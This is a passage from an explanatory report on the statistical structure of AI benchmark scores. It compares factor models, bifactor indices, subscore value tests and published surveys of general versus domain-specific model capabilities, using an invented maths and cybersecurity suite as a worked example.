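The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the mismatch per degree of freedom, so lower is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's mismatch with the mismatch of a baseline model (subscript 0) in which no benchmarks correlate. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. By a common rule of thumb, a model is acceptable if its RMSEA is at most about 0.06 and its CFI is at least about 0.95.

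For a one-factor model of the invented suite, *F* is 0.434. Subtracting the four loadings from the six correlations leaves 2 degrees of freedom. With 101 AI models, χ² is 43.4, the RMSEA is 0.45 and the CFI is 0.84, so the one-factor model fails both criteria by a wide margin. A model with two correlated factors fits exactly, with an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. The Kaiser rule found one factor in the same correlations because it depends only on how much variance each component explains. Confirmatory analysis tests whether one factor can reproduce the correlations, and no single factor can produce 0.8 in one part of this matrix and 0.6 in the other.

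### Four ways to arrange the factors

Analysts usually compare several arrangements of factors.

| Model | How it accounts for the correlations | Result for the invented suite |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Every benchmark reflects the same ability | Implies 0.67 for every pair, so it fails |
| Correlated factors | Each domain has its own ability, and the abilities correlate | The two abilities correlate at 0.75 |
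| Higher-order | A general factor affects the domain abilities, which affect the scores | The general factor loads 0.87 on each domain ability |
| Bifactor | Each benchmark reflects a general factor and a separate domain factor | Loadings of 0.77 on the general factor and 0.45 on the domain factor |

The last three models fit the suite equally well. In the higher-order model, the general factor is linked to a benchmark through the domain ability, so the two loadings multiply to give 0.87 × 0.89 = 0.77, the same as the bifactor loading. In general, the bifactor model is more flexible because the balance between general and domain loadings can differ from one benchmark to the next.

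Squaring the bifactor loadings divides each benchmark's variance into 60% general, 20% domain-specific and 20% unique. The general factor's share is 75% using the first principal component, 67% using a one-factor model and 60% using a bifactor model. Claims that a general factor accounts for most of the variance in a suite are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same method.

Choosing a structure by fit alone favors the bifactor model because it is so flexible. *Evaluating bifactor models* reports that published comparisons usually find that it fits best, and recommends reporting other indices as well. Strauss and Preacher's *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure* describes bifactor structures as over-represented among preferred solutions. To check for this problem, analysts can assign the questions to benchmarks at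 random and fit the model again, as *AI Cartography* did. If a structure fits almost as well with the labels scrambled, most of its advantage came from flexibility. Analysts can also test the structure's predictions on results left out of the fit.

### How much of the score is general

Omega hierarchical, or ω_h, measures how strong the general factor is in a bifactor model. It is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor. In the invented suite, the total of the four standardised scores has a variance of 12, which is the sum of all sixteen entries in the correlation matrix. The general factor contributes the square of its summed loadings, (4 × 0.775)², or 9.6. So ω_h is 9.6/12 = 0.80.

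Explained common variance (ECV) is the proportion of the benchmarks' shared variance that the general factor explains, so it excludes uniqueness. Each benchmark has a communality of 0.8, and the general factor accounts for 0.6 of that 0.8, so the ECV is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

*Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory*, a study of a medical questionnaire, treats a scale as essentially one-dimensional if its ω_h is at least 0.80 and its ECV is at least 0.70, though it describes these values as guides rather than decision rules. The invented suite meets both, so a tester following this standard would stop looking for separate domains, even though the one-factor model fits the suite badly. An ω_h of 0.80 means that the total score mostly measures the general factor, but it doesn't show whether the two abilities need separate scores. Reise, Scheines and colleagues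 compared ω_h and ECV with fit indices such as RMSEA and CFI as signs that data are "unidimensional enough" for a one-factor model. They were concerned with whether such a model would bias later estimates, so their answer may not suit someone who wants to detect an AI model with unusual hacking ability.

The R Documentation page for *omega*, a function in the statistical software R, describes one way to calculate ω_h. The analyst fits factors that may correlate, factors the correlations among them, and converts the result into general and domain loadings. With only two domains, the second step has no unique answer because there is only one correlation. The general factor's loadings on the two domain abilities need only multiply to that correlation, 0.75, so both could be 0.87, or they could be 1 for mathematics and 0.75 for cybersecurity. In the second case, the general factor is mathematical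 ability, mathematics has no domain factor of its own, and cybersecurity has a larger one than it would with equal loadings. The fit is still exact and ω_h rises only to 0.82, but the description of what the models can do is quite different. Zinbarg, Revelle and Yovel, in *Estimating ωh for structures containing two group factors*, warn that any constraint an analyst adds to get a unique answer can bias the estimate.

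### Item response theory with several abilities

Factor analysis of whole benchmarks ignores differences among the questions inside them. Multidimensional item response theory works with individual questions and gives each AI model several abilities. With two abilities, the usual formula is

*p* = σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*)

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weights of those abilities in the question, and *d* is its difficulty. Take a code-breaking problem with weights of 0.5 for mathematics and 1.5 for cybersecurity, and a difficulty of 0. A model with abilities of 1 and −1 has a 27% chance of solving it, while a model with −1 and 1 has a 73% chance. Both models average zero, so a formula that used only this average would give each of them 50%.

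The analyst fits a one-ability model and multidimensional models, which include several abilities, then tests whether the extra abilities improve the fit by more than added flexibility alone would. Sinharay and colleagues argue that anyone using a multidimensional model should show that the sample is large enough to estimate it reliably, that it fits the responses better than a one-ability model, and that its ability scores are more informative than simple subscores. In the comparisons they review, ability scores from multidimensional models differed little from simpler scores that combine results across domains.

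### Residual correlations

Fit indices measure how badly a factor model fits overall but don't show where it fits badly. To find out, an analyst can examine the correlations that the general factor leaves unexplained. In the invented suite, a single factor implies a correlation of 0.67 for every pair of benchmarks, which leaves residuals of +0.13 for pairs within a domain and −0.07 for pairs between domains. Dividing these by 0.33, the variance of each benchmark's residual, gives residual correlations of +0.40 within a domain and −0.20 between domains. Adding a second factor reduces every residual correlation to zero.

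Statisticians call this last condition local independence. Once the statistical model includes the right abilities, knowing whether an AI system solved one task should give no further information about whether it will solve another. *AI Cartography* tested for violations by estimating, for each pair of questions, how much the model's fit would improve if that pair were allowed an extra correlation of its own. It repeated this over many random samples of questions to see which violations were stable.

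A violation can also occur without a neglected ability if two questions share a passage of text, use the same software environment or are near-duplicates. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* similarly warns that apparent subscales in questionnaires may partly reflect similar wording or question order. If Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 drew on the same archive of hacking challenges, their residuals would correlate even if hacking were not a separate ability. Adding a third cybersecurity benchmark from an unrelated source would help to show whether the correlation came from the shared archive or a separate hacking ability.

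### Haberman's test for domain scores

Even if a second ability is real, it may not justify a separate score. Exam boards face this problem because students and teachers want separate results for each topic, called subscores. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes that a subscore adds value if the observed subscore predicts the true subscore more accurately than the observed total score does. The true subscore is the average subscore a test-taker would get over many equivalent versions of the test.

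The yardstick is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). An analyst who knew nothing about a test-taker would guess the mean, and the PRMSE is the fraction of the squared error in that guess that a better predictor removes. For the best straight-line prediction, it equals the square of the correlation between the predictor and the true subscore:

PRMSE = (covariance)² / (variance of the true subscore × variance of the predictor)

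If we count each benchmark's uniqueness of 0.2 in the invented suite as error, the true part of each maths score has a variance of 0.8. The two maths benchmarks also have a covariance of 0.8, so their true parts are the same quantity, the true maths score.

One predictor is the average of Maths 1 and Maths 2. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.9, and its covariance with the true maths score is 0.8. Therefore

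PRMSE = 0.8² / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.89

The other predictor is the average of all four benchmarks. Its variance is 12/16 = 0.75. Its covariance with the true maths score is the average of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which is 0.7. Therefore

PRMSE = 0.7² / (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.82

Since 0.89 is larger than 0.82, the maths score is worth reporting, and by symmetry so is the cybersecurity score. If true maths scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in estimating them would be 6.7 points using the maths average and 8.6 points using the overall average. The overall average has less measurement error because it uses twice as many benchmarks, but half of those benchmarks measure cybersecurity instead of maths.

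Treating the uniqueness as error is a choice, and a sensible one for AI benchmarks. Someone who reads a cybersecurity score usually wants to know about hacking in general, so for them, whatever doesn't carry over to a second cybersecurity benchmark is noise. It may not be luck, though. A benchmark with thousands of questions may rank models almost identically every time, in which case its uniqueness may be mostly a real skill at that kind of question.

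The result depends on this noise as well as on how distinct the domains are. Suppose the benchmarks were less reliable, with correlations of 0.5 within a domain and 0.375 between domains. The true domain scores would still correlate at 0.75, so the models' abilities would be as uneven as before. But the PRMSE would be 0.67 for the domain average and 0.68 for the overall average, so the domain average would be too noisy to add value.

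Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, used simulations to find a shortcut:

value-added ratio ≈ 1.15 + 0.51*r*₁ − 0.67*r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the subscore's reliability and *r*₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error. The equation approximates the ratio of the two PRMSEs, so a subscore is worth reporting if the result is above 1. With reliable benchmarks, *r*₁ is 0.89 and *r*₂ is 0.75, and the equation gives 1.10, close to the exact ratio of 1.09. With unreliable benchmarks, it gives 0.99, and the exact ratio is 0.98.

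Few exam subscores add value. Sinharay and colleagues report a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no subscore that did. In simulations, subscores generally needed about 20 questions and a corrected correlation below about 0.85 to have much chance of adding value. Even a long subscore can fail. In one school test, a subscore based on 55 questions had a reliability of 0.85, but the total score predicted the true subscore slightly better, with a PRMSE of 0.87.

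They also show that short subscores can be a poor basis for advice. From one exam for teachers, they made three roughly equivalent forms, each with ten maths and ten science questions. On the first form, 373 candidates scored a weak 5 in maths and a strong 7 in science. On each of the other two forms, only about half of these candidates scored higher in science than in maths, so advising them to work on their maths would often have been wrong.

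Two subscores can also correlate weakly because they are unreliable, even when they measure the same ability. Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education*, divided a psychology exam into factual and conceptual questions, and the two subscores correlated at only 0.54. Their reliabilities were just 0.52 and 0.58, and dividing 0.54 by √(0.52 × 0.58) to correct for this gives a correlation of 0.98. The two parts measured almost the same thing, and neither subscore added value.

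Haberman's test can support reporting a single total score even when confirmatory factor analysis supports several factors in the same data. In *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning*, two correlated factors fitted 827 people's questionnaire answers better than one, but the total score predicted both factors more accurately than the separate scores did (PRMSEs of 0.80 and 0.90, compared with reliabilities of 0.71 for each separate score). A good fit for several factors is therefore not enough reason to report several scores.

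An evaluator can also combine the maths and cybersecurity averages to estimate a model's true score in either domain. In the invented suite, the best prediction of the true maths score gives the maths average a weight of 0.80 and the cybersecurity average a weight of 0.13. This raises the PRMSE only from 0.89 to 0.90, because the maths benchmarks are already reliable. With the unreliable benchmarks, it would rise from 0.67 to 0.72. Sinharay and colleagues recommend such weighted scores but admit that they are hard to explain. For example, a model's cybersecurity score could rise because the model had improved at algebra, and its developer might well object.

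### Conditions that mislead the tests

All the figures for the invented suite assume that the correlations are exact, but analysts have to estimate them from a limited number of AI models. With 30 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.6 runs from about 0.31 to 0.79, and the interval around 0.8 runs from 0.62 to 0.90. These intervals overlap so much that an analysis could easily miss the domains. With 300 models, the intervals shrink to 0.52 to 0.67 and 0.76 to 0.84.

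Haberman's test has the same weakness. If the correlation within domains is 0.8, domain scores stop adding value once the correlation between domains exceeds about 0.72, which is well inside the interval for 30 models. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) therefore suggests testing whether a subscore's advantage is statistically significant instead of only checking which PRMSE is larger.

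Having many questions does not make up for having few models. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 AI models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The correlations between questions were too poorly determined for confirmatory factor analysis, so they used four cruder statistics and simulated thousands of samples of the same size to see how each behaves. When the simulated models had only one ability, subject labels still accounted for 3.1% of the variance in the leading components on average, so a real result has to be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. Simulations with several abilities showed how often each statistic would detect them, which matters for interpreting a negative result.

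A large sample of AI models provides less information than its size suggests if many of them are near-copies of one base model. Suppose an analyst has 11 models and finds exactly the correlations of the invented suite. For one factor, χ² is 4.3, below the usual threshold of 6.0 for 2 degrees of freedom, so the analyst would not reject the one-factor model. If the sample contained ten identical copies of each model, the correlations would stay the same and the analyst would have no new information, but χ² would rise to 47 and the analyst would decisively reject the one-factor model.

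Developers make near-copies of models by retraining them slightly, merging them or compressing them. *AI Cartography* warns that these near-copies make estimates look too precise and bias the estimated factor structure towards the largest model families. For example, a hundred variants of one base model that is unusually good at hacking would raise the correlation between the two cybersecurity benchmarks and strengthen the apparent domain factor. Keeping one model per family avoids this but shrinks the sample. Alternatively, researchers can include family membership in the statistical model, or resample whole families when estimating uncertainty.

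Missing scores bias the results in different ways depending on how analysts fill them in. If a fifth of the scores on each benchmark are missing at random and the analyst replaces them with the benchmark's mean, the correlations fall by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.64 and from 0.6 to 0.48, so the general factor looks weaker than it is. Filling the gaps with predictions from each model's overall score makes the general factor look stronger than it is, because the filled-in scores fit a single factor perfectly. Sharma and colleagues note that counting missing answers as wrong can create a false domain when the gaps are concentrated in one subject, for instance because a safety filter blocked the questions.

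Saturation can produce an extra factor even when benchmarks measure only one ability. Imagine five AI models that differ in a single ability. On each of two easy benchmarks they score 0, 50, 100, 100 and 100, and on each of two hard ones 0, 0, 0, 50 and 100. No weaker model outscores a stronger one on any benchmark. The two easy benchmarks correlate perfectly, and so do the two hard ones, but an easy benchmark correlates with a hard one at only 0.56. An analyst might take this for two abilities, especially if the easy benchmarks happened to be in mathematics and the hard ones in cybersecurity.

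The number of benchmarks per domain also affects the count. With *n* benchmarks in each of two domains and the same correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 + 0.2*n*. An analyst using the Kaiser rule would therefore miss the second ability with two benchmarks per domain, where the eigenvalue is 0.6, but find it with five, where it is 1.2. With only one benchmark per domain, no analysis of benchmark scores can find it. If the suite contained only Maths 1 and Cyber 1, with their correlation of 0.6, the general factor would leave 40% of the variance in each unexplained, and the analyst could not tell how much of that was ability in the domain and how much was specific to the benchmark.

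## What surveys of benchmark scores have found

Since 2023, researchers have found between one and eight factors in real benchmark scores. The surveys, nearly all of them exploratory, consistently found that AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Estimates of how much of the variance a general factor explains range from about 50% to 90%, and researchers disagree about whether the rest is more than noise.

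### The first surveys

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, versions of GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public evaluation suite. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Using a rule that weighs fit against simplicity, the researchers settled on three factors, which they named comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means predicting the next piece of a text, which is how developers first train these models. The three factors correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51.

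They found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability.

The three-factor model fit the data poorly by the usual standards, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. The researchers attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with few models. This produced nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models. Two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.1. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly describe how those two differ from the other 27.

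*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found a much simpler structure in a much larger sample, 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The mean correlation between tests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. One factor also accounted for 85% of the variance in a second sample of 88 models on ten language tests. Ilić had expected several narrower factors beneath the general one but did not find them. Parallel analysis suggested a second factor in the larger sample, but it was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA, and it correlated with the first at 0.8.

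The choice of tests made this result more likely. Ilić started with 60 tests and kept only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. This removed the hardest tests, on which only the best models could have shown any differences. Of the 22 that remained, 19 were subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Ilić also split the tests at random into two groups, whose general factors correlated at 0.99. But both groups consisted mostly of MMLU subjects, so this correlation does not show that a very different set of tests would give the same factor.

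Ilić and Gignac chose their twelve tests to cover four abilities: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. Their planned model had a general factor above these four, but it failed because some estimated variances were negative, which is impossible. A one-factor model also fitted poorly. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined. They also had to allow three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. Although they used confirmatory software, they found this structure by trying alternatives on the same data, so it needs testing on new AI models.

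The published correlations help explain why mathematics did not get a factor of its own. The seven tests of knowledge, reading and everyday situations correlate with one another at 0.91 on average. The five mathematics tests correlate at only 0.64, both with one another and with the other seven. A model's score on one mathematics test therefore predicts its knowledge of history or law as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test. Measurement error may be partly responsible, since one of the mathematics tests had only 29 questions and a reliability of 0.72.

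### Newer models and benchmarks

More recent surveys also find a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used scores published by Artificial Analysis and found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Parallel analysis supported no other factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

The researchers then gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology. In one, the model sees a grid of shapes with one missing and chooses the shape that completes it. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns, among the six models with scores on both. With so few models, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Still, they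 raise the possibility that the general factor looks so strong because most popular benchmarks are alike.

Epoch AI took a simpler approach and correlated the models' ranks on each pair of benchmarks. Ranks are less sensitive than raw scores to benchmarks that are nearly saturated. The typical correlation was 0.73, which Epoch describes in one place as the median for 17 benchmarks and in another as the average for 15. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common, but two unrelated rankings of only five models would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

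Epoch also divided the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, but reported the results inconsistently. Its summary gives a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, while its description of the analysis reverses these figures. The summary is probably right, since it adds that benchmarks correlate nearly as strongly across categories as within them.

The order matters for whether the categories mean anything. If the summary is right, Spearman's calculation gives 0.68/0.79, or 0.86, which suggests closely related but separate abilities. If the figures are the other way round, the result is 1.16, and the categories do not correspond to separate abilities at all. (This is a rough check, because it uses medians and treats all four categories alike.)

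Maimon and colleagues found the most factors, eight, across 60 models and 44 tasks, most of which involve language. The factors range from general language understanding to graduate-level reasoning, and they don't simply follow the format of the tasks. For example, summarising an article and answering questions about a passage fell under the same factor, while two tests of whether one sentence follows from another fell under different factors.

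Some of these eight factors are more convincing than others. The strongest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is only 0.38, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variance in any task. The factors changed little when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random. But when the researchers fitted the factors to 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones, the squared error was three to four times as large as for the older models. Maimon and colleagues conclude that newer models have mostly moved within the same set of skills, though an error that large could also mean that the skills themselves are changing.

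They also compared their results with ratings on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) for 13 models. The average of the eight skill scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. The eight skill scores may describe a model's strengths in more detail, but averaging them did not improve predictions of which models people prefer overall.

### Epoch's "Claudiness" component

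Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics).

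In a parallel analysis, the second component was on the borderline of significance and the rest looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
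| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Solve physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The component contrasts agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps to reach a goal, with vision and hard mathematics. A model one unit above average on all seven benchmarks gets a value of 0.58, because it gains 1.47 from the four agentic benchmarks and loses 0.89 on the three vision and mathematics benchmarks. A model one unit above average on the agentic benchmarks and one unit below on the other three gets 2.36. A high value therefore means that a model is unusually good at agentic tasks compared with vision and mathematics, not that it is good at everything.

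Epoch called the component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest values all came from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found similar differences between developers in the errors of their one-number model.

This evidence is only suggestive. Epoch named the component after seeing the results, and the ten models at its two ends date from June 2024 to August 2025, so later models may not follow the pattern. The pattern may also come partly from how Epoch filled in missing scores, replacing each with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models, this method copies the family's strengths and weaknesses into the missing scores. Epoch treats the component as a bit of evidence that developers improve many separate abilities at once, rather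 than one deep ability.

### Why the counts disagree

Krakauer found the largest general component, which accounted for 90% of the variance in his main analysis. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but that analysis used only the 19 models that had scores on all of five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science.

| Survey | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Method | Result |
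|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić, leaderboard sample | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis | One factor (85%) |
| Ilić, language tests | 88 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor (85%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | General factor (66%) and a knowledge and reading factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor (75%) |
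| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Epoch AI, components | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 onwards | PCA | General component (about half) and a borderline second |
| Epoch AI, ranks | At least 5 per pair | 15 or 17 | Rank correlation | Typical correlation of 0.73 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | One component (90%) |

**Choice of benchmarks.** The share of variance explained by the first component depends on which tests are included. Based on the correlations from Ilić and Gignac, it would be about 92% for the seven tests outside mathematics and about 71% for the five mathematics tests, with the same 591 models. Similar tests make the general component look larger, which helps to explain why it accounted for 85% of the variance in Ilić's MMLU subjects but only about half in Epoch's mixture of science, coding, games and video.

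Detecting a narrow factor also requires several benchmarks that measure it. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM includes several direct tests of text prediction. Most later surveys leave such tests out, so they could not have found that factor even if it still existed.

A survey that includes many tiny models alongside large ones will find a stronger general factor than one limited to large models, because the tiny models do badly on everything, which produces high correlations between benchmarks. Ilić's models had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the sample of Ilić and Gignac, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor but only 0.11 with the knowledge and reading factor. Scores on the general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

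The choice between PCA and factor analysis makes little difference when one dimension dominates. Ilić calculated general scores both ways, and they correlated at 0.99. The choice matters more for the smaller dimensions. When Maimon and colleagues repeated their analysis with PCA, they got rather different dimensions after the first, and the two methods' rankings of the models correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73.

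Whether factors may correlate has an even larger effect. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads whatever the tasks have in common across the factors instead of collecting it in one general factor. Ilić avoided rotations that force factors to be uncorrelated because they mathematically rule out a general factor. The eight factors are therefore compatible with a strong general factor, just as the invented suite of mathematics and cybersecurity benchmarks could be described either by two uncorrelated factors or by a general factor and a contrast.

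Only 0.02% of the scores in Ilić's data were missing, compared with 58% in Krakauer's table. Keeping only the models with all five scores avoided having to estimate missing ones, but it left out half of the sample and favoured models from the period when developers reported all five benchmarks. Epoch kept more models and benchmarks by estimating the missing scores, so part of the structure it found depends on those estimates.

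### The effect of release dates

The most serious problem with these surveys is that AI models improve every year, which can make two benchmarks correlate strongly even if the abilities they measure are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of two parts:

score = release-date effect + skill at that benchmark

The release-date effect is the same on every benchmark and for all models from the same year, and its variance across all years is 3. Each skill has a variance of 1 and is independent of the date and of every other skill. The variance of each score is then 3 + 1 = 4. The only thing two benchmarks share is the release-date effect, so their covariance is 3, and the correlation is

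3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75

Within a single year, the release-date effect is constant. Only the independent skills vary, so the correlation is zero.

The length of the period can therefore determine how general the models seem. Suppose the sample covers five years with equally many models from each, and the release-date effect rises by the same amount every year. Shorter samples from the same data would then give these results for a suite of ten benchmarks:

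| Years in the sample | Variance of the release-date effect | Correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.27 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The first row closely resembles the real surveys, and a parallel analysis would confirm a single strong factor. That factor would help predict that a model from year five will beat a model from year one, but it would not help in choosing between two models from the same year, because within a year a model's scores on nine of the benchmarks would not predict its score on the tenth.

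Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own correlations. METR's measurements of task length cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so their order can vary more from one benchmark to another.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from his 19 models' scores by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After this adjustment, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with a mean of 0.71. If the five benchmarks had shared only the effect of release date, the component's share would have fallen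 to around 20%, or somewhat more by chance in so small a sample.

On this evidence, the confound accounts for only part of the general factor. The correction could remove too little or too much. Subtracting a straight-line trend removes only steady progress, and Krakauer found that progress sped up around the middle of 2024, so some of the shared trend could remain in the corrected scores and keep the correlations too high. But if newer models really do have more of some general ability, removing the trend also removes part of that ability. The corrected figure suits comparisons between models of a similar age, but it understates what all the models in the sample have in common.

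### Models released close together

A more direct test is to analyse only models from a short period. Krakauer did this for two periods, using the same five benchmarks and seven models in each. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024.

A general factor therefore appeared even among models of similar age. With only seven models, though, a large first component can arise by chance. In Krakauer's simulations of unrelated scores for samples of the same size, the first component explained about 58% or more of the variance in one sample out of twenty. Both real figures are well above that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but neither is a precise estimate.

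Restricting the dates also doesn't limit a sample to the most advanced models of the time. Developers often release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones, as Anthropic did with the three versions of Claude 3 in Krakauer's data. These differences in size can produce a general factor even among models released in the same month. To find out whether the best models differ along one dimension or several, an analyst would have to exclude the small ones, which would shrink these samples further.

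Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 77% as a sign that developers began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or use tools. He argues that release dates cannot explain the fall because each period was too short for a trend. But the first period lasted about a year and the second only six months, so models had more time to improve together in the first, which by itself would give it a larger general component.

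He also reports a share of 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards, but this is based on four benchmarks and only four models, too few models for a parallel analysis. None of his parallel analyses confirmed a second component, but the method can miss a real second ability when a suite has only a few benchmarks.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation in the residuals. After he removed the first component from the scores of all 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain in one area at the expense of another. However, the method itself produces a negative average. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five residuals must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its predicted score on some benchmarks must be below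 it on others. If the residuals have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not such trade-offs exist.

The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average. The residual correlation was 0.59 between the two hardest benchmarks, MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. This could reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine procedures, as Krakauer suggests, or difficulty alone, because easy benchmarks saturate earlier than hard ones. When he analysed the two periods separately, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. With seven models in each period, a fall that large would be borderline evidence of a real change even if the pair had been chosen in advance. The evidence is weaker here because any of ten pairs could have shown such a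 fall.

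## Whether several abilities explain and predict results better than one

The surveys used different AI models, benchmarks and methods, so we can't tell from their results whether narrower abilities add anything to a general one. A fairer test is to fit different statistical models to the same answers, then compare how well each reproduces the correlations and predicts data left out of the fit. Statistical models with several abilities usually do better than those with one, but sometimes only slightly, and some of their advantage comes from being more flexible.

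### Six structures fitted to one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers more than 4,000 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025 and six benchmarks with about 20,700 questions in total. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test academic knowledge, MATH Level 5 tests mathematics, BBH and MuSR test reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Fitting every question at once would take too much computing, so the researchers drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this 400 times.

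Four of the structures are standard: one factor, correlated factors, higher-order and bifactor. The fifth gives each benchmark its own ability and assumes that these abilities are unrelated, as people implicitly do when they treat each column of a leaderboard as a separate skill. The sixth is a bifactor model whose benchmark-specific factors can correlate with one another.

The comparison uses two measures of prediction. The first, AUC, is the probability that the fitted structure gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The second is the average gap between the predicted probability and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0.

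| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

(A more detailed analysis in the paper gives slightly different predictive figures for two structures: an AUC of 0.915 and an error of 0.25 for one factor, and 0.94 and 0.22 for the higher-order structure.)

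Independent factors fit very badly because the benchmarks correlate strongly. A single factor fits much better, and adding benchmark-specific factors improves the fit again. But no structure comes close to the usual standard of 0.95 on the comparative fit index (CFI), so even the best one leaves much of the correlation among the answers unexplained.

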